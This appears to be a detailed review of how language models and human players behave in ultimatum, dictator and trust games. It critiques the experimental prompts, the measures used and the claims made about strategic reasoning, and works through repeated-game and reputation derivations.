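The heading "DG allocation > UG Offer?" in the paper's summary table has the inequality reversed. The table marks the first five models "Yes", but the text and the reported means both show that these models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. The technical identifiers the paper lists for "GPT-5.1" and "Opus 4.1" belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results in those two rows may come from different models than the ones named.

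The villagers' average of 19% is a low benchmark, since Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to draw out low offers and human proposers usually offer around 40%. GPT-5.1's 45% is far above the villagers' average but only slightly above the usual one. The villagers also never played the dictator game, so nobody knows how much people's offers would differ between the two games with these instructions.

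Offers varied widely between sums, which the averages don't show. As dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000, while its ultimatum offers stayed between 42% and 50%. The gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers therefore rose from 4 points to 30 and then fell to about 1, mostly because its dictator offers changed. At 200,000 rupees the gap is less than twice its standard error, so the data don't firmly establish that it is positive. A player might give a smaller share as the sum grows, but it is hard to think of a motive for being stingy only at the middle sum.

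Claude Sonnet 4.5 is just as erratic. In the dictator game, it gave exactly half in all 300 runs at 20 rupees and did the same at 200 and 200,000, but it gave exactly one-fifth in all 300 runs at 2,000. It offered 40% of 2,000 rupees in the ultimatum game, so the gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers was positive at that sum, at 20 points, and negative at the other four. Sorting this model into either group by its average is misleading.

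Repeating a prompt can add little information, as those identical replies show. A standard error of zero means that the model always gives the same answer to one particular prompt. It doesn't measure how much the answer would change if the researcher rephrased the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to return a usable number. Polachek and colleagues requested 300 answers for each game at 2,000 rupees but could use only 181 dictator gifts and 188 ultimatum offers. If the lost answers differed from the rest, the averages are biased.

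The models also responded differently from the villagers to the size of the sum and to wealth. The villagers' offers fell steadily from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the sum rose, starting from 6%. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth, whereas nine of the ten models offered less when they supposedly already had 493 rupees. The estimated drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5.

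### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the textbook self-interested player. It gave nothing in almost every run as dictator. As proposer, it most often offered one rupee but frequently offered more. Polachek and colleagues publish two examples of the reasoning it wrote before answering, both for a sum of 20 rupees.

In the first, DeepSeek-R1 starts from the theoretical answer of 1 rupee, then notes that an insulted responder might refuse and cost it the other 19. It recalls that responders often reject offers below 20%, which is 4 rupees here. After considering 3, 4 and 6 rupees, it chooses 5 as the safer offer. This is close to the selfish proposer's calculation, since the responder's income matters only because it affects whether she accepts.

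The second example is longer and less decisive. DeepSeek-R1 again considers the risk of refusal, but it also tries to work out which answer the prompt's author wants. The instructions favor 1 rupee, while the request to answer like a human favors something nearer 8 or 10. It considers whether the experiment tests if participants follow the advice, or whether the user wants the game theory solution. It changes its answer many times and ends at 5 rupees again. Here fear of refusal competes with a guess about what the prompt's author wants, which has no counterpart in the proposer model.

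These examples show that DeepSeek-R1 can connect a larger offer to the responder's veto, but they aren't typical of its choices. An offer of 5 rupees is unusually generous for the model, which offered about 1.3 on average at this sum. Polachek and colleagues publish no reasoning from the dictator game. That reasoning might have shown whether the model gave nothing because it had noticed that the other player couldn't refuse.

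DeepSeek-R1 has the smallest of the five positive gaps, at 4 points, even though its reasoning contains an explicit strategic calculation. The instructions may have kept its offers low by stating that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount.

### What the instructions add

Polachek and colleagues tell the player twice in each prompt that the lowest offer brings the highest earnings. This is true in the dictator game, but in the ultimatum game it is true only if the responder accepts. They therefore also explain twice in the ultimatum prompt why a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. This complicates the comparison between the games, because the ultimatum prompt adds both a veto and an argument that the veto is harmless.

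A selfish player who believes this argument offers one rupee. Kimi K1.5 offered one rupee in all 300 ultimatum runs at 20 rupees and in all 300 at 200 rupees. The advice probably lowered the other models' offers too, so the models with a positive gap had one despite the advice.

The proof in the previous section implies that believing the argument can't by itself make the gap negative, so belief doesn't explain why Kimi K1.5, as dictator, gave 25% of 20 rupees and 47% of 200. But a model may also treat the longer argument as a stronger request to offer little, which could reverse the gap without changing what the model expects from the responder.

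Both prompts also ask for an answer "as if you are human", so even a positive gap may reflect a prediction of human behavior rather than the model's own response to the veto. Polachek and colleagues tested a second ultimatum prompt that repeats this request at the end. The added sentence raised offers by an estimated 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and lowered them by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not add it to the dictator prompt, so its effect on the gap is unknown. Still, Kimi K1.5's reversed gap of 31 points is weak evidence of a motive if repeating one request can change its ultimatum offer by 30.

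The prompts also require the models to answer with only a number. Such answers are easy to analyze, but they don't show whether the model understood the rules or reported the right quantity. The ultimatum prompt first explains what the offer "specifies for yourself" and then asks for the amount to give to the responder. A model that returned its own share by mistake would look extremely generous. Schmidt and colleagues found GPT-3.5's mistakes only because they asked it about the rules, and Polachek and colleagues report no such check.

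### The same models with plainer prompts

Studies with more neutral instructions help show what the advice did. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT split $100 in both games, using instructions that tens of thousands of people, mostly students, had received on a teaching platform. Each version played each role 30 times. The older version, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, typically offered more in the ultimatum game than it gave in the dictator game, as people do. The version based on GPT-4 gave exactly half in both games, so its offer gap was zero.

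With plain instructions, GPT-4 offered 50% in both the ultimatum and dictator games, so the gap was zero. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, the average gap was −26 points because its ultimatum offer fell to 23% while its dictator gift stayed almost the same, at 49%.

GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts as Mei and colleagues and collected 50 answers per game from each of five leading models. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, usually chose $50 in both games. With the instructions from Polachek and colleagues, GPT-4o still gave 46% as dictator but offered only 34% as proposer. This suggests that much of the reversal in these two models came from the advice in the ultimatum prompt rather than from a settled preference for powerless recipients. The evidence is indirect because the experiments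 also differed in currency, in the request to answer like a human, and in the release of GPT-4o. A direct test would run both games with and without the advice on a single release.

Gemini 1.5 Pro changed even more between the two experiments. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, it often split the money evenly as dictator but offered $90 to $99 of the $100 as proposer in many runs. They interpret these high offers as altruism, but altruism alone would also raise the dictator gift, and fear of refusal hardly justifies giving up nearly everything. With the instructions from Polachek and colleagues, the same model offered about 2%.

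Gemini 1.5 Pro may have answered $95 because it was naming the amount it would keep. That would mean an offer of $5, which is much closer to its later behavior. Nobody has tested this, and the model may instead have followed advice that it received in one experiment but not in the other. Araujo and Uhlig also found offers well above half in some models, so a misreading need not be the cause. Asking the model to state both players' shares would show whether it misread the question.

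An equal split in the ultimatum game is hard to interpret by itself, as another analysis by Mei and colleagues shows. They looked for the weight *b* that best explains each player's choices if the player maximizes

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

A selfish player has *b* = 1, and a player who wants the largest total has *b* = 0.5. Averaged over all the games, *b* = 0.5 fitted the chatbots best. In the ultimatum game alone, the best fit was *b* = 1. This doesn't mean the chatbots became selfish in that game, because many of the human responders demanded about half, so a proposer does well for herself by offering half. A selfish player might therefore make the same ultimatum offer as GPT-4, and only GPT-4's dictator gift rules out selfishness.

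The formula can't explain the dictator gift. The two payoffs always add up to the same amount, so a player with *b* = 0.5, who weights both equally, would be indifferent between all splits. Mei and colleagues also fit a version that uses the square roots of the payoffs, in which equal weights favor an equal split.

Other results from the same study suggest that the older ChatGPT responded to the veto while GPT-4 did not. The older model offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder, perhaps because that role made the possibility of refusal more prominent, while GPT-4 still offered half. The older model also gave more as dictator when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice or told it that the host of the game was watching. Since both prompts had this effect, the model may have been responding to any hint that someone would judge its answer, although giving more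 when watched looks like concern for reputation.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* reports that Brookins and DeBacker had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They found GPT-3.5 more inclined to fairness than people are. Their work often appears alongside the experiments above, but it did not include an ultimatum game, so it can't be used to calculate the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers.

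*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tests Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B in both games. As dictator, the model gave away 46.4% of the stake when the prompt assigned it no personality. The study found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates generous from selfish dictator choices. Shifting the activity in the generous direction also raised ultimatum offers, and shifting it the opposite way lowered them. So at least in this model, whatever drives dictator gifts also affects ultimatum offers. The experiment doesn't show how much the responder's power to reject adds to those offers.

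### Does a reversed gap mean that a model cannot reason strategically?

Polachek and colleagues call the five models with positive gaps "strategically sophisticated" and the other five "strategically unsophisticated". They suggest that the second group failed to distinguish a game with a veto from one without.

Kimi K1.5 gave 37% in the dictator game and 6% in the ultimatum game, and GPT-4 gave 49% and 23%. A player who fears refusal would give more in the ultimatum game, not less. Both models clearly reacted to some difference between the prompts, though. Confusion between the games can't explain these gaps, because a player who can't tell the games apart should give about the same in both.

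The label fits Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5 particularly badly. A self-interested proposer who accepts the argument in the prompt should offer the minimum, and both models came close to doing so. Polachek and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 Pro's behavior as similar to what standard economic theory predicts. It seems odd that both models gave more in the dictator game, where they had no strategic reason to give anything, but this doesn't show that they are bad at anticipating responders.

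Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away half of 200 rupees in the dictator game but offered 40% in the ultimatum game. It may have applied a different standard to a recipient who could not refuse, like the player in the previous section who gives more to someone at her mercy. Its ultimatum offer could still be strategic, since human responders reliably accept offers of about 40%.

A gap of zero between a model's ultimatum and dictator offers is also weak evidence against strategic reasoning. GPT-4's equal splits in the experiment by Mei and colleagues could come from a preference for equality or from a habit of answering "$50". Any such habit wasn't universal, because when GPT-4 was the responder, the lowest offer it would accept was most often $1, with a second peak at $50. It usually accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician and usually demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator. GPT-4 therefore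 distinguished at least some roles within the ultimatum game, but this doesn't establish why it offered half as proposer.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* provides more direct evidence that GPT-4 can respond to refusals. It had pairs of GPT-4 players divide $100 in each of five rounds, always with the same partner. Proposers lowered their next offer by about $1 to $4 on average after an acceptance and raised it by about $4 to $8 after a refusal. This held whether the prompt described the players as selfish or as concerned with fairness. The prompts also told them to maximize their payoff and think strategically, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would adjust its offers this way without those instructions. Still, the results suggest that the model understands what a refusal means.

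Positive gaps need the same caution, because a model can produce one by predicting what human proposers would offer, or through an unexplained drop in its dictator gift, as GPT-5.1 did at 2,000 rupees. A better test would vary the responder's stated acceptance threshold, as suggested in the previous section. A model that accounts for refusal should offer more once the threshold exceeds what it would otherwise offer. Polachek and colleagues describe only one kind of responder, so they can't separate a model's predictions about responders from how it uses them.

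### Models without a matched comparison

The newest models for which these studies report both a dictator gift and an ultimatum offer came out in 2025. *BehaviorBench* uses both games and includes several models from 2026, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it asks the models to predict what a population of human players will do. It then measures how far the predicted answers would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. Across the single-round games, this distance was between 21 and 27 for the three models, compared with about 2 for a fresh sample of the human answers. The distance doesn't show whether predictions were too high or too low, so it can't show whether a model expects people's offers to exceed their gifts. It also can't show whether the model's own offers would exceed its gifts.

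None of these studies reports an offer gap for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Older models' results are a poor guide to the gaps these models would show, because the gap has varied widely between versions. With the instructions from Polachek and colleagues, the average gap for OpenAI's models was 13 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −26 for GPT-4, −12 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-5.1. For Google's models, it rose from −6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

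## What trust-game returns with and without a future measure

The sender in a trust game cannot reject what the trustee returns, so the trustee's only strategic reason to return money is that the sender, or someone who learns what the trustee did, may deal with him later. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the usual form of the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, with this reason removed. Their players were anonymous, met once, and could neither sign contracts nor punish each other.

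EconPort's handbook page *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of the 32 senders passed on some of their $10. The average transfer was $5.16, which the experimenters tripled to $15.48, and Cox gives the average return as $4.66. Trustees therefore returned 30% of what they received, less than the third that senders needed to break even, and the average sender lost 50 cents. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders have lost money in many later experiments too.

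Few trustees behaved like the average one. Of the 28 whose senders sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and 12 returned more than the sender had sent.

Researchers can calculate an average return share in two ways. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, divide the average amount returned by the average amount available to return. Others might average the trustees' individual shares. Suppose one trustee receives $30 and returns $15, while another receives $3 and returns nothing. The first method gives 45% and the second 25%, so two studies with identical data could report different figures.

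The sender has already made her only decision and will never know who the trustee was, so the whole return is residual giving as far as she is concerned. The trustee might still want to impress the experimenter, so Berg and colleagues kept the choices anonymous from themselves too. This precaution may matter little. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 players and reports that it had no significant effect on behavior.

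### How a future makes returning pay

In the repeated game, the same two people play, and after each round the game continues with probability *d*. The sender gets a fresh $10 each round and sends all of it, and the trustee receives $30. He can return $15 or nothing. If he ever returns nothing, she never sends again.

A selfish trustee who always returns $15 keeps $15 a round and expects to earn

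15 + 15*d* + 15*d*² + … = 15/(1 − *d*).

A trustee who keeps the whole $30 earns nothing in later rounds. If he returns half each round, he expects to earn 15/(1 − *d*) dollars in total, where *d* is the chance that the game continues after each round. Returning half is therefore at least as profitable as keeping everything when *d* is at least 0.5. He expects $75 from returning half if *d* is 0.8, but only $18.75 if *d* is 0.2, in which case he does better to keep the $30.

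The sender's threat to stop sending is believable because she would lose money by sending once she expects the receiver to keep everything. The receiver, in turn, has no reason to return money once he expects no more transfers.

If the sender insists on a share *r* of the $30, the trustee keeps $30(1 − *r*) each round. Returning that share is worthwhile for him if *d*, the chance of another round, is at least *r*. A selfish trustee will therefore return up to a share *d* to keep the transfers coming, but nothing in a single game. With a 40% chance of another round, he will return as much as $12, which gives the sender a profit of $2.

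A trustee with a large return gap may still care about the sender. Suppose a trustee values each dollar the sender earns at 50 cents. He keeps everything in a single game, because returning a dollar costs him more than the sender's gain is worth to him. In the repeated game, he returns half whenever *d* is at least 0.3, partly because he would be sorry to see the sender cheated. At *d* = 0.4, his return gap is 50 percentage points, while the selfish trustee cheats in both games and has a gap of zero. The gap shows that the future affects what a trustee returns, but it doesn't show whose future income he cares about.

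### A known last round

When players know which round is last, backward induction rules out returns only if each player is certain that the other is selfish. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that some doubt can be enough to make selfish players cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reuben and Suetens (2012) explain in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* that selfish people may cooperate because they believe that some others reciprocate without a strategic reason.

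The same logic works in a trust game with two rounds. Suppose the sender can send either nothing or $10, which becomes $30 for the trustee, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the trustee is honest and always returns half. A selfish trustee will keep everything in the last round, but she still sends because she expects to get back 0.7 × $15 = $10.50. This gives a selfish trustee a reason to return half in the first round. If he does, he keeps $15 and then takes $30, for a total of $45. If he keeps everything in the first round, he ends up with only $30, because she learns that he is selfish and sends nothing in the second.

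When the sender is less than two-thirds confident that the trustee is honest, selfish trustees imitate honest ones only some of the time, so each return makes her more confident. She is willing to send in the first of two rounds if her initial confidence is at least 4/9, and in the first of *n* rounds if it is at least (2/3)^*n*, which is about 6% in a seven-round game. A few honest trustees can therefore lead selfish ones to return money often.

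High returns early in a repeated trust game are poor evidence of kindness, because a selfish trustee can imitate an honest one to gain more in later rounds. Returns in the last round are more informative, since the trustee then has no later rounds to gain from. Returns may also start to fall a round or two before the last, as some selfish trustees stop imitating honest ones.

### Altruism and reciprocity in a single return

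To separate altruism from reciprocity, Cox compared trustees with dictators who held the same sums but had no favor to repay. In the ordinary trust game, senders passed on $5.97 and trustees returned $4.94 on average. The matched dictators gave $2.06. Cox attributes the $2.06 to unconditional concern for the other player's payoff and the remaining $2.88, or 58% of the return, to reciprocity. Trustees returned 28% of the tripled transfer, while dictators gave 12% of the same amount.

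Ashraf and colleagues describe reciprocity's share of the returns in Cox's experiment as relatively small, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. But the averages are uncertain. Each group had only 32 pairs, and Cox's statistical tests give different results. A comparison of the two means gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.018, a rank-based test gives 0.061, and a test for any difference between the two distributions gives 0.219. The difference is clearest after the largest transfers. When the sender passed on all $10, five of 13 trustees returned at least $10, compared with one of the 13 matched dictators.

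Two later experiments found less reciprocity. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, ran Cox's three games with online workers and cut the stake from $10 to $1. Trustees returned 34% of what they received, and matched dictators gave 29%. None of Cox's tests found a significant difference, but the estimated difference of 9 cents had a standard error of about 14 cents, which is too imprecise to rule out reciprocity. Mayo and colleagues found weak evidence of reciprocity when they also accounted for how long people had waited and how fast they decided. Drucker and colleagues' online replication found no clear reciprocity, though it confirmed that senders send more when trustees can pay them back.

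The result may depend on how unequal the players are when the trustee decides. In Cox's game, a $10 transfer leaves the sender with nothing and the trustee with $40, while a $2 transfer leaves them with $8 and $16. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, used the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they will do in each possible case. This let them compare returns at the same starting inequality, and they did find reciprocity.

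The dictators' $2.06 can't be read as pure altruism either, because these dictators were usually richer than the person they gave to and may have disliked being ahead. That dislike can't explain all such giving, though. *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2005) reports a dictator game in which both players started with $10 and the experimenters tripled every gift. Any gift put the dictator behind, yet 63% of dictators gave something.

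Other evidence also links returns to a general willingness to share. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, describe an experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri and Lata Gangadharan in which people played several games. Trustees who returned at least a third gave $1.89 on average in a separate dictator game, while the others gave $0.83. Ashraf and colleagues tested students from several countries and found that a trustee's gift as dictator accounted for most of what they could explain about the trustee's returns, while the amount the sender had passed on added less.

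One of the referees of Cox's paper objected that the subtraction assumes a person brings the same preferences to all three games. The games may call up different fairness norms, and people may apply a different rule of thumb to each. Cox left this question to later research. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked people how they perceived the two games, and found that they saw the same game in quite different ways and that the order of the games affected their perceptions. The $2.88 may therefore partly reflect differences in how people understood the games, as well as a wish to repay the sender.

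### Separating reputation from expectations

Researchers have usually looked for strategic cooperation in repeated games, where cooperation tends to collapse in the last rounds. A strategic player stops cooperating at the end because there are no later rounds in which he could benefit from it. But a player who cooperates as long as the other does will also stop if he expects the other to stop, so the size of the collapse doesn't show how many players are of each kind.

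A second method compares partners, who play every round together, with strangers, who meet someone new each round. Both groups get the same amount of practice, but only partners expect to play each other again. Reuben and Suetens list studies that found differences between the two groups in several games, including a trust game, and note that people typically cooperate less with strangers. In a 1988 public goods experiment, however, James Andreoni found more cooperation among strangers. Strangers may also cooperate less because they expect less of each other, so these comparisons don't show how much of the cooperation is strategic.

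Reuben and Suetens solved the problem by asking people what they would do in each case. In their sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first mover cooperates or defects and the second mover responds. Each earns 22 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 33 and the other earns 10. Pairs stayed the same, and after each round the game had a 60% chance of continuing.

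In every round, the second mover chose what to do in each of four cases, depending on whether the first mover had cooperated or defected and whether the round was the last. He then learned which case applied. Because his choices for a cooperative first mover took her cooperation as given, his expectations about her could not affect them. A second mover who repaid cooperation only when the game would continue was building a reputation, a pattern that Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, call instrumental reciprocity.

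When the first mover cooperated, second movers cooperated 48% of the time if another round would follow and 21% if not. This 27-percentage-point gap is the closest human counterpart to the difference between trust-game returns with and without a future, with expectations held fixed.

Reputation building made up 33% of second movers' strategies, and always defecting made up 44%. Strong reciprocity, which here means repaying cooperation even in the last round, made up only 6%. Of second movers' cooperative choices, 57% came from reputation building, 17% from people who cooperated unconditionally, and 14% from strong reciprocity.

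The answers also explain why cooperation by both players together was 33 points lower in last rounds than in continuing ones. Reuben and Suetens attribute about 14 of those points to second movers who had been cooperating strategically, another 19 to first movers who expected this, and less than one to second movers reacting to more defection. A researcher who attributed the whole drop to the second movers' strategy would have estimated its effect at more than twice its true size.

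These figures come from 30 pairs who played one repeated game, and they may not apply to other games. An earlier version of *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation* found, with two groups of subjects, that how much strategic players contribute to the final drop in cooperation depends on how profitable cooperation is. Reuben and Suetens also think their estimate of strategic cooperation may be a lower bound, because people in other experiments cooperated more as they gained experience with repeated games.

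The reputation builders weren't necessarily calculating well, either. Reuben and Suetens give the threshold for cooperation between selfish players as

(temptation − cooperation) / (temptation − defection),

where each word stands for a payoff. For the trust game above, this is (30 − 15)/(30 − 0) = 0.5, as before. For their own game it is (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or about 0.61, and they deliberately set the chance of continuing just below it. Reputation building could then pay only if some first movers were reciprocators. Under simplifying assumptions, 2.8% would have been enough. In practice, a reputation builder could expect 48.0 points and someone who always defected could expect 48.1. People conditioned their behavior on the future even though it made almost no difference to their earnings.

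### First-round and last-round returns

Repeated play with the same partner gives players future rounds to consider, but as *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* points out, it also lets them learn about each other. By the last round, a trustee may feel that he knows the sender, have several generous transfers to repay, and understand the game better, none of which applies in the first round.

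Suppose a trustee returns 30% in a single-round game. In a seven-round game where the sender treats him well throughout, he returns 50% in the first round and 40% in the last. A researcher could make three comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| First round minus single game | The future | 20 points |
| Last round minus single game | The shared past | 10 points |
| First round minus last round | Both | 10 points |

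The prospect of more rounds raised returns by 20 points, but returns dropped by only 10 within the repeated game because gratitude kept the last one high. If the sender had been stingy, resentment could have lowered the last return and made the trustee look more strategic than he was. An average over all seven rounds mixes the effect of future rounds with these reactions to the sender.

The first-round comparison is the cleanest of the three because the trustee has no history with the sender in either game. The transfer must be the same in both games, though, because senders may send more when they expect a long relationship, and trustees tend to return a larger share of a larger transfer. The researcher can fix the transfer or use the strategy method, although Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report conflicting evidence on whether the strategy method lowers returns.

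Averages from later rounds can also mislead because cheated senders stop sending. If five of ten trustees always return half and the other five always return nothing, the average return share in the first round is 25%. The five cheated senders then keep their money. From the second round on, only the honest trustees receive anything, so the average rises to 50% even though no trustee has changed behavior. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to follow the same trustees from round to round and report how many still receive money.

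Returns can also change when there are no future rounds. In a second treatment, Berg and colleagues gave new players a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done, then had them play once. The average transfer hardly changed, at $5.36, but the average return rose from $4.66 to $6.46, or from 30% to 40% of the amount received. The increase in returns was significant only at the 10% level. If it is real, knowing how other people play can raise returns by 10 percentage points, and players in a repeated game gain similar knowledge by playing.

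Wording can also affect how players behave. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which players in the sender's position trusted more when the instructions called the other player a "partner" rather than an "opponent". They also describe one in which trustees returned more after reading that both players could gain from trust. Instructions for a repeated game may well include similar language.

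Reuben and Suetens avoid most of these problems by asking the same person, at the same moment, what he will do if the game continues and what he will do if it ends, so his history with the other player is identical in both cases. Their method would be easy to use with a language model, since a researcher can give the model the same record of earlier rounds twice and change only the sentence about whether another round follows.

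## Trust-game returns by language models

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared how much ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now called Gemini) returned in trust games with and without future rounds. They typed the games into the public chat websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so their results describe models that the companies have since replaced.

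### Three chatbots in single and repeated games

Both players start with 12 points. The sender passes 0, 4, 8 or 12 points to the receiver, and the experimenters triple the amount. The receiver may then return any part of his total, including his own 12 points. In the single game, the players meet once. In the repeated game, they play six rounds together and know this from the start. A third version also lasts at most six rounds, but a die is rolled after each round and a six ends the game, so it lasts about four rounds on average.

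Ou and colleagues measure returns as a share of everything the receiver holds, which gives lower percentages than measuring them as a share of the tripled transfer. After an 8-point transfer, the receiver holds 36 points. If the receiver returns 17% of them, the sender gets back about 6 points, a quarter of the tripled transfer. By this measure, a sender breaks even when the receiver returns 17% after a transfer of 4 points, 22% after 8 and 25% after 12. For the same three transfers, the players end up with equal amounts when the receiver returns 33%, 44% and 50%.

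The table compares the single game with the first round of the repeated game, when the players have no shared history. Ou and colleagues report some of the chatbots' returns only relative to human returns, so those figures could be off by a point because of rounding.

| Player | Single game | First of six rounds | Return gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 17% | 34% | 17 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% | 19 |
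| Claude | 23% | 21% | −2 |
| Bard | 27% | 18% | −9 |

All three chatbots returned more than people did in the single-round game, where a receiver has no strategic reason to return anything. Only ChatGPT-4 returned much more when further rounds would follow. This increase is about the same size as the human one, but ChatGPT-4's returns are harder to explain as strategy. It returned 51% on average, which is more than a receiver needs to return to equalize the players' payoffs, whatever the transfer. A selfish receiver who wanted the transfers to continue could have returned much less and still given the sender a good profit.

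According to the paper's text, however, only Claude strategically distinguished the two games, by sending and returning more in the repeated one. Claude did send more in the repeated game (over 60% of its points, compared with about 50%), but it returned slightly less in the first round than in the single game. The claim about returns may rest on later rounds, which the paper discusses in the same passage. If so, it doesn't establish a return gap, because by then a receiver is also reacting to the sender's earlier choices. Claude's increase in sending disappeared in the die-ended game.

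Human senders passed on about half of their points in the single game and roughly 65% in the first round of the repeated game. Human receivers returned about 3 percentage points more for every 10 extra points the sender passed on, so larger transfers would account for about 5 of the 17 points in the human gap. ChatGPT-4 sent about half in both games, so larger transfers can't explain its gap.

The human participants were 82 women from an earlier experiment on testosterone, some of whom had received the hormone. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is narrow, but cite a meta-analysis that found no difference in how much men and women return.

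A more serious problem is that each chatbot played both sides. In the single game, the model played against itself 30 times in one query, and in the longer games it played five whole games per query. A model that makes both players' moves doesn't face a separate sender who might punish a low return. The model may also treat 30 single games in a row as one long game, which would raise its returns in the single game and make the gap between the single and longer games too small.

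Senders' reactions show whether a receiver had anything to gain from generosity. When a human receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender's next transfer was about 14 percentage points higher. A receiver who holds 36 points thus gives up 3.6 points and gains about 5 in the next round, after the larger transfer is tripled. In the six-round game between chatbots, senders did not reward generosity. ChatGPT-4's and Bard's transfers hardly changed after a larger return, and Claude's fell. A receiver who correctly predicted this would have had no strategic reason to return more, so ChatGPT-4's extra generosity came either from a miscalculation or from another cause.

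### The effect of a persona

Ou and colleagues also told the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish individuals. The researchers compared the chatbots with people who had given less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game and people who had given at least 15.

| Player | Selfish: single game | Selfish: first of six rounds | Unselfish: single game | Unselfish: first of six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
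| Humans | 18% | 28% | 20% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7% | 19% | 50% | 53% |
| Claude | 0% | 0% | 38% | 29% |
| Bard | 17% | 9% | 37% | 32% |

ChatGPT-4's gap is 19 points without a persona, 12 with a selfish persona and 3 with an unselfish one. Switching from the selfish to the unselfish persona raises its return in the single game by 43 points, more than twice the largest gap. Treating the 19-point gap as a settled trait of the model is therefore risky.

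A selfish Claude returned nothing even with five rounds left. A selfish player would do this if they ignored the future or expected senders not to reward them. Selfish humans raised their returns by 10 points and unselfish humans by 17, which supports the earlier point that a large gap doesn't show that someone is selfish.

Other studies give the model a biography. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play the trust game as 53 different characters, and it sent an average of $6.90 of its $10, with a median of $7. In Ou and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT-4 had no persona and sent only about half of its money. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the characters' behavior is a poor guide to how the model plays by default.

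Xie and colleagues included a dictator control for senders rather than trustees. As in Cox's group B, the other player received the tripled money but could return none of it. GPT-4's characters still sent $6.30, only 60 cents less than in the trust game. In Cox's experiment, people sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the control, a difference of $2.40. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, but its difference was only a quarter as large, with a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.05. Over 90% of what GPT-4 sent didn't depend on the chance of a return, compared with 60% for people. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B did not send more in the trust game than in the control.

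*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* reports returns by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which played characters built from answers to the World Values Survey. The amount returned rose roughly in line with the amount sent. Senders made a profit at most transfer levels, so the characters must have returned more than a third of the tripled money at those levels. The trustees in Berg and colleagues' experiment returned 30%, which left senders with a small loss. Gemini's returns are predictions about survey respondents, so they don't show what it would return without a character to play.

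### Agents told to maximize their own gain

Some newer experiments assign the model an objective in the prompt. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), every prompt describes the model as a self-interested, far-sighted and rational agent whose sole objective is its own long-run payoff. Zhu and colleagues varied whether the game had a known end and whether players could learn how others had behaved.

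Their main test is a donation game in which one player, the donor, can give up 1 unit so that another gains 5. Nine copies of the same model play 36 rounds, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay the donor, who can gain only through reputation. In games with gossip, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors can read it. In the prompt, the experimenters tell the agents either that there will be 36 rounds (the finite version) or that rounds will continue indefinitely (the indefinite version), although they stop the indefinite version after 36 rounds too.

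The agents' instructions also include a discount factor, γ, which sets how much a unit in the next round is worth compared with a unit now. Suppose that everyone gives only to players with a clean record and that players alternate between giving and receiving. A donor who gives can then expect

−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on. Giving is therefore in a donor's interest if γ is at least 0.2, and the main experiments set it at 0.99. This incentive requires both gossip and an indefinite game. Without gossip, nobody learns of a refusal, and with a known last round, backward induction rules out giving from the start. Even with gossip and no fixed end, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, because a donor gains nothing from a good record if nobody rewards it.

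The table shows how often donors gave. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models.

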